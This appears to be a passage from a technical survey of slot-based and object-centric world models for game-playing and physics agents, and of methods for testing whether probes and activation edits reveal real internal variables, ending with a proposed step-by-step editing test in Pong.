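The most relevant system for Atari is OC-STORM, introduced in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley et al., 2025). A person marks the important objects in a few frames, so OC-STORM doesn't use slot attention to discover them. A pretrained segmentation network then tracks the objects and produces a vector for each. In Pong, the marked objects are the ball and the two paddles. The world model, a modified version of STORM, receives the object vectors along with the ordinary picture.

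The table compares the two after 100,000 steps of play. The percentages put random play at 0% and human testers at 100%.

| | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18 | 21 |
| Breakout | 41 | 52 |
| Boxing | 81 | 92 |
| Mean of 26 games | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| Median of 26 games | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Mean of 13 games with all key objects detectable | 147.7% | 186.2% |
| Mean of the other 13 games | 80.8% | 83.4% |

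The gain comes mostly from games in which the segmentation network can find all the important objects. OC-STORM also learned faster than STORM in most of the boss fights Zhang and colleagues tried in Hollow Knight, a modern game with much busier scenery. They don't claim that the model is causal.

### Hiding an object and changing the world

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* points out that dividing a state into objects is different from capturing how interventions change that state. Two related projects show how large this difference can be.

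*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) hides some objects' slots during training in all but the first frame, and the model has to infer them from the visible slots. Hiding four slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions about videos of colliding objects from 47.7% to 68.8%. The model also planned about as well as DINO-WM, which uses features of image patches, while using about 1% as many input features. But hiding a slot changes only the model's input. The slots it has to infer still come from the original, unchanged video. Nam and colleagues state that they don't claim to have identified causes.

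*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) intervenes in the simulated world instead. Resani and Shi save the simulator's state, run it once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and train the model to predict the difference. One of their tests has four objects in a ring, each affecting the next, and three slots for irrelevant variables that were correlated with the action during training. When they required only that the action enter through a single slot, the model picked an irrelevant slot in every test case. When they also trained it on which slot responded first, it picked the right object in 99.95% of cases.

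The most accurate predictor in that test had no mechanism for directing the action to a particular slot. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a slot model has the right interactions between objects, and an edit would depend on those interactions. Resani and Shi tested an intervention on the action, but they didn't change an object's slot and run the model from there.

### Do cleaner slots help?

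*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separating objects better improves planning. It used two robot manipulation tasks rather than games. In Push-T, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in the other task an arm moves a cube.

The evaluation used two metrics, FG-ARI and mean best overlap (mBO). FG-ARI measures how closely the slots' grouping of foreground pixels matches the true grouping. For each object, mBO takes the slot that overlaps it best and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If a ball covers 4 pixels, and its slot covers those and 4 pixels of background, the overlap is $4/8 = 0.5$.

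Nazirjonov and colleagues saved one encoder, SlotContrast, at several stages of its training, built a world model on each version and kept the planner the same. In Push-T, planning success had a correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO, although the gains levelled off once the slots were good. Later versions of an encoder may be better in other ways, so better separation of objects can't be assumed to explain the whole correlation. In the cube task, where random actions succeed 48% of the time, the gains levelled off early.

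They also compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, the encoder in Causal-JEPA. VideoSAUR's slots split objects and mix them with the background. The table gives the percentage of Push-T problems solved with zero, one or two slots hidden during training.

| Encoder | Receives the agent's own position | None hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
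| SlotContrast | no | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

Hiding slots helped only when the slots were poor and the model also received the agent's position. This casts doubt on the idea that the mask teaches the model how objects interact, at least in these tasks. VideoSAUR's 74.7% may be the most important figure for editing, because it came from slots that plainly fail to separate the objects. A planner can do fairly well with such slots, so its success doesn't guarantee that each slot contains one object. High FG-ARI and mBO scores may not guarantee this for Pong either, because a large object can dominate them while a small, important one contributes little.

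The slots helped less with robustness. When colours changed in Push-T, SlotContrast kept the highest success rates, but the success rate of DINO-WM, which has no slots, fell only moderately. The success rate of LeWM, which learns a single vector from scratch, collapsed. SlotContrast and DINO-WM both build on pretrained image features, which probably explain most of their robustness. All three models failed when an object changed shape.

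### Has anyone edited a slot?

A slot is easy to locate because its shares of the patches show which part of the picture it covers. The ball's column is harder to locate because it is one property in a vector that also encodes the ball's appearance. Feng and colleagues fitted linear probes for such properties in their world of simple shapes. Grouping image features into slots generally made position and velocity easier to read but colour and shape harder. Separating constant from changing properties gave better results for both kinds.

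The closest thing to moving an object is in *DDLP* (Daniel and Tamar, 2023), a video model that represents a scene with particles, which play much the same role as slots. Daniel and Tamar change an object's particle in the first frames, such as the one on a green ball, and the model generates the video that follows. The model has no agent, so they can't test whether the edit changes an agent's choice of action.

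Zhang and colleagues came closest to deleting an object. In Pong and Boxing, they gave OC-STORM only the object vectors, without the picture, and randomly set some of them to zero to imitate a segmentation network that misses objects. The agent trained with these gaps from the start, and it scored worse when they were more frequent. Zhang and colleagues measured total scores, which don't show where the model expected a missing ball to go or how the agent's next move changed.

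No published study seems to have moved, swapped or deleted one slot in a game-playing agent and checked both the predicted future and the chosen action. The test would be fairly simple in ObjectZero. A researcher could replace the target's slot with one from a picture in which the target is elsewhere, leave the other slots unchanged and rerun the search. The predicted slots should show the target in its new place, and the robot's finger should go there. Exchanging two complete slots would be a good control, because ObjectZero processes all slots with the same networks and adds up the results, so their order shouldn't affect the action.

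Even then, the old position might still be stored elsewhere. Other slots may contain some information about the target. COMET's transformer also uses up to ten time steps, so an edit to the latest slots would conflict with the earlier ones. In OC-STORM, the ordinary picture would still show the ball in its old position.

### Are slots worth building in?

Slots have helped performance less than the enthusiasm for them would suggest. ObjectZero only matched its counterpart without slots, and STICA gained little from slots in the world model alone. Slots also suit some games poorly. Designers must choose the number of slots in advance, and the computation needed for interactions between all pairs grows with the square of that number. Zhang and colleagues kept the picture in OC-STORM because object vectors describe walls and open spaces poorly. Their segmentation network can also confuse identical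 objects. In Othello and Sokoban, the useful variables belong to squares, and researchers edited them in networks without slots.

Slots could make edits more dependable. Unlike an edit along a probe's direction, replacing one slot leaves the other slots unchanged, at least until the next prediction. After that, the result depends on whether the model has correctly learned how objects interact, and Resani and Shi's test shows that it may not have. Pong would be a good game for testing slot edits because it has three moving objects that are easy to tell apart, and nobody has yet shown that editing an ordinary Atari world model can put the ball in a chosen place.

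## What a probe or an edit proves, and stricter tests

If a researcher edits an Atari world model and the ball appears in the chosen column of the next frame, the model may still have no variable for the ball's column. The probe used to make the edit may itself have computed the column, or the edit may have produced the right picture through a mechanism that the model never uses in ordinary play. Researchers have described several errors of this kind, mostly in work on language models, and ways to check for them.

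### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measure this by training a second probe of the same design on a control task with random labels. In their grammar experiments, each word had one random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe. They define a probe's selectivity as

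$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task} .$$

A probe's selectivity is different from an edit's selectivity. For Othello, a control task could assign D5 a random owner for each possible pair of latest moves. Suppose a linear probe scores 99% on the real owners and 55% on the random ones, while a large nonlinear probe scores 99% and 95%. The second probe can evidently memorise arbitrary labels, so its 99% is weak evidence about the network. Low selectivity doesn't show that the network lacks the variable, though, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it leaves open where the probe's accuracy comes from.

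What a probe proves depends on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that suits games better. It shuffles the real labels, but only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. In Othello, a researcher would swap board labels only between positions with the same move number. The shuffled labels would still show the board filling up, so a probe that relied on this alone would score equally well on the real and shuffled labels. Garg's floor for Othello serves a similar purpose.

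### Linear probes without linear representations

Linear probes can memorise less than nonlinear ones, but their success doesn't show that the network stores a variable in a simple linear form. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) points out that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A high probe score may therefore reflect the number of activations more than what the network learned.

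For example, suppose the ball is equally often in columns −1, 0 and 1, and two networks represent it as follows.

| Ball's column | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

A linear probe that reads the first number is perfect on both networks. But the states of network A lie on a straight line, and those of network B lie on a curve. Kutluozen and colleagues tell such cases apart by reversing the probe, so that a linear function predicts the activations from the variable. This works perfectly for network A. For network B, it predicts the first number but not the second, which is the same for columns −1 and 1. The two numbers have variances of 2/3 and 2, so the share of the variance it explains is

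$$R^2_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{2/3}{2/3 + 2} = 0.25 .$$

In a simulation with two variables and 1,024 features, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both trained and random networks. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained to make the variables linearly readable, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues also propose testing whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the variables, and whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. The features of six pretrained vision networks were more structured than random features, but fell well short of these standards.

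These tests are hard to pass, and a low reverse score rules out only the strong claim that the chosen variables account for most of the variation in the activations. A variable for who owns one Othello square would score low because the network also tracks the other 63 squares. The simplest form of the objection also fails for Othello-GPT, because probes could not recover the board from the 512 activations of an untrained network.

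### Edits outside the normal range

The curve in network B can also make edits unreliable. Moving the ball from column 0 to column 1 by editing along the probe's direction changes $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. The probe's output is now 1, but a real ball in that column produces $(1, 3)$. The state $(1, 0)$ never occurred in training, so the later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common methods of editing activations, including sparse autoencoders and shifts along the average difference between two groups of inputs. With all three, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other, even though such methods often change behaviour as intended.

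An experiment can be valid even if the edit puts the network in an unusual state. Flipping D5 by hand in Othello-GPT can create a board that no game reaches, so the activations may have to be unusual too. It matters more whether the later layers then work in their usual way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this on three language tasks in GPT-2 and found that about 1% or fewer of the successful edits relied on later activity outside its normal range. The problem may be rare, though nobody has made the same measurement in a game-playing network. Where the rules allow, a researcher can choose an altered position that real play could reach, show it to the network and compare the resulting activations with the edited ones.

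### Dormant paths

An edit can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x .$$

The third activation carries the input. The first also contains it, but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

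Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two activations. The state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch turned a difference in the first activation, which the output ignores, into a change in the second, which no ordinary input changes. The third activation is still 1. Because the output is 5, the researcher could mistake this direction for the place where the network keeps its input.

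Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. In a sentence where Mary and John go out and John then gives something to someone, the model should predict "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents the order of the two names. Patching one direction among a layer's neurons removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Copying the whole layer, which includes that direction, had no such effect and even increased the preference by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the main vector that passes between layers held up much better, with effects of 140.7% before the same change and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

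In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. The patches among the neurons changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think the shift in preference still matters because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer.

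Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third activation is the obvious place to patch. If they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But it falls only because they leave the remaining direction shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the network has only one output, so this example can't show whether the test works.

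The GPT-2 results are better evidence, especially the failure of the whole-layer patch. Researchers who edit one direction should therefore also patch the whole component containing it, and check that the part of the direction that affects the output varies between ordinary inputs.

### Copies that survive an edit

Other errors make a real variable look unimportant. The maze agent seems to track the cheese outside the 11 channels that researchers edited, and later layers of Othello-GPT can undo an edit that flips a disc. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components in language models, which become active only when another component stops working.

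*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that if removing one direction has no effect, the network may still need the information, because another copy may remain. Training a new probe on the activations after the removal tests for this. If the new probe can still read the information, another copy survives. Singh and colleagues used this check to rule out a second linear copy of the board in Othello-GPT's sixth layer.

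Sometimes a readable direction does lack the expected role. *Reading the Room* (2026) studied a direction in recurrent world models that indicates when the model's predictions are unreliable. In all five separately trained models, editing the direction changed the probe's later readings more than control edits did, but it didn't clearly change the error of the next prediction in any of them. The direction apparently doesn't cause the unreliability it indicates.

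### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues calculate the completeness and selectivity of an edit from the readings of a separate validation probe. Let $\hat{P}$ be the probabilities that this probe gives to a variable's possible values after the edit, and $P^*$ the intended probabilities. For an edit that sets a new value, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*) ,$$

where $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For a variable that should stay the same, selectivity is

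$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m} ,$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$.

Suppose an edit is meant to turn D5 white, and the validation probe then gives white a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The edit should not affect D4, but the probabilities of black, white and empty there change from $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$ to $(0.7, 0.25, 0.05)$. This is a change of 0.2 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 0.79 and reliability is 0.84.

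In tests on BERT, no method was reliable at every layer. Linear edits worked better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. Setting a new value was much more reliable than erasing the old one. If one method fails at one layer, that is therefore weak evidence that the variable can't be edited.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edit a model's activations without a probe, changing them until the output favours a chosen continuation. They also score completeness and selectivity. In a game, the chosen continuation would be the network's next move, so this method would be a poor test of whether a board variable determines that move.

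### Removing chess pieces

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested probe edits in hundreds of thousands of cases on a 12-layer chess network trained on written games. They took the square the network was most likely to output next and subtracted the probe's vector for the piece there. They then added up the probability the network gave to legal continuations.

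| Change to the activations | Board used to judge legality | Probability on legal continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Real board | 99.7% |
| None | Piece removed | 41.0% |
| Probe edit | Piece removed | 88.8% |
| Adding activations from six tokens later | Real board | 55.0% |
| Adding activations from six tokens later | Later board | 62.0% |

Random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits, so the direction of the edit clearly matters, not just its size. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely improved on the 41.0% without an edit.

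As with Karvonen's edits, part of the improvement may come from the network avoiding the removed piece. One of Davis and colleagues' examples does not have this problem. White has a pawn on e4 that can capture a black pawn on d5, and the network gives this capture a probability of 75.8%. The edit moves the black pawn back to d7 and another black pawn from e7 to e5, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then gives 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn, although the edit did not change the variable for e4. This is better evidence that the network computes the consequences of an edit, but it comes from a single position.

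Davis and colleagues also compared games that reach the same board by different moves. The activations for the shared board were more alike than those for unrelated positions, especially in deeper layers. This suggests the same edit could work regardless of how the position arose.

### One edit and twelve predictions

A stricter test edits a model once and checks whether the model itself carries the change forward. Liu and Chen did this with their 192-number recurrent model of two discs that may collide, a physics simulation rather than a game. They trained it on ordinary motion and on examples in which one disc's velocity suddenly changes.

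To construct the edit, Liu and Chen first collected 1,024 pairs of latent states, with and without a change in velocity. They subtracted one state from the other in each pair and used a standard matrix method (singular value decomposition) to find the directions that best summarise the differences. A linear formula then used the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change to decide how far to move along each direction. The edit is

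$$z^* = z + U_4 c ,$$

where $z$ is the original latent state, the columns of $U_4$ are four directions, and $c$ contains the four distances. This is a rank-4 edit because it uses four directions. They tried several numbers of directions, and four was the smallest that passed their tests.

Liu and Chen compared the model's 12 unaided predictions with the simulator's result for the altered velocity. They also tried no edit, a random edit of the same length, an edit to the wrong disc and an edit at the wrong time. They had first checked that the model could predict the result when they showed it the altered velocity in the normal way.

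They then applied the procedure, without further changes, to three newly trained models. At least two had to pass both with and without collisions between the discs, and two did. The third passed with collisions, where 97.3% of cases met all the criteria, but failed without them, where 71.1% did. The random edits didn't pass in any of the three models.

Edits to a disc's position passed the basic check on the predicted motion in all three models used for development, but so did random edits and no edit at all, so the check was evidently too loose to detect shifts of this size. In all three models, the edits failed the test of whether they worked better than edits to the wrong disc. Position might still be editable by another method, but without the controls, this experiment would have looked like a success. Zhang's edits to IRIS lacked a comparison with random directions.

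After one step, less than 3% of the edit's effect remained within the four directions and the rest had spread through the other activations, so the directions don't store velocity separately from the rest of the model. The model had trained on sudden changes in velocity, so the same method may work less well on an ordinary game-playing agent.

### Predicting and encoding in either order

An edit to a world model is useful only if the model's predictions follow the rules of its world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if two routes give the same latent state. One route encodes the current situation and predicts the result of an action. The other takes the action in the real environment and encodes what happens:

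$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) .$$

Here $s$ is the real state, $a$ is the action, $f$ is the real environment, $\hat{f}$ is the model's prediction and $r$ maps a real state to a latent one. The encoding $r$ must also map different real states to different latent states. Otherwise a model could pass by mapping every real state to the same latent state.

To test a longer rollout, they start from one encoded state and predict $H$ steps with the recorded actions. Latent rollout consistency compares the predicted state $\hat{z}_H$ with $z_H$, the state encoded from the real observations:

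$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat{z}_H) .$$

A perfect model scores 100%, and always predicting the average state scores 0%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and two other latent world models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple physics tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. These aren't games either. The models often earned high rewards even when their rollouts were poor. For example, a version of TD-MPC2 that received one picture at a time plus the true velocities scored 865 on the pole task, close to the 878 scored by a version that received the full physical state. But the first version's rollout consistency fell from 79.5% after ten steps to 5.0% after 30.

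Probes can miss such failures completely. In one experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true physical state as the latent state and the real simulator as the model, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. Probes remained perfect at every noise level because the encoding never changed, but rollout consistency and reward fell. Similarly, a probe could find the ball in every real Pong frame even if the model predicts the wrong bounce.

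A model with a low score can still be useful for planning. In MuZero, encoded and predicted states can drift into different regions while the network still computes the right values from both. A faithful model must also keep details that never affect the reward, such as the lamp in the corridor example. Rollout consistency therefore works best together with probes and a comparison of the predicted objects.

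### A test in Pong

For a convincing test in a game, a researcher could take a MuZero-type agent that plays Pong and try to move the ball to another row:

1. Choose the layer, the edit method and the criteria for success on one set of trained agents, then fix them before testing new ones.
2. Probe for the ball's row in unseen games. Compare the result with probes on raw pixels and an untrained network, and with labels shuffled among similar moments of play.
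3. Write the new row into the console's memory and show the agent the resulting frames. If its predictions are already wrong, an edit can't provide a fair test.
4. Return to the original frames and make the edit once. Use separately trained probes to check that the ball's row changed and that its column, its velocity and the paddles did not. Compare the edited activations with those from step 3.
5. Let the model predict several steps without further edits, and compare the ball's path and bounces with those in the altered game.
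6. Repeat the test with no edit, a random edit of the same length and an edit to a paddle instead of the ball.
7. Rerun the search with the original move probabilities at the root. The values of the moves should change because the predicted ball takes a different path, and the chosen move should change to match.
8. If the edit fails, look for other copies of the ball's row and try another method before concluding that the agent doesn't use it.
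9. Repeat the fixed procedure on several newly trained agents and report every result, including the failures.
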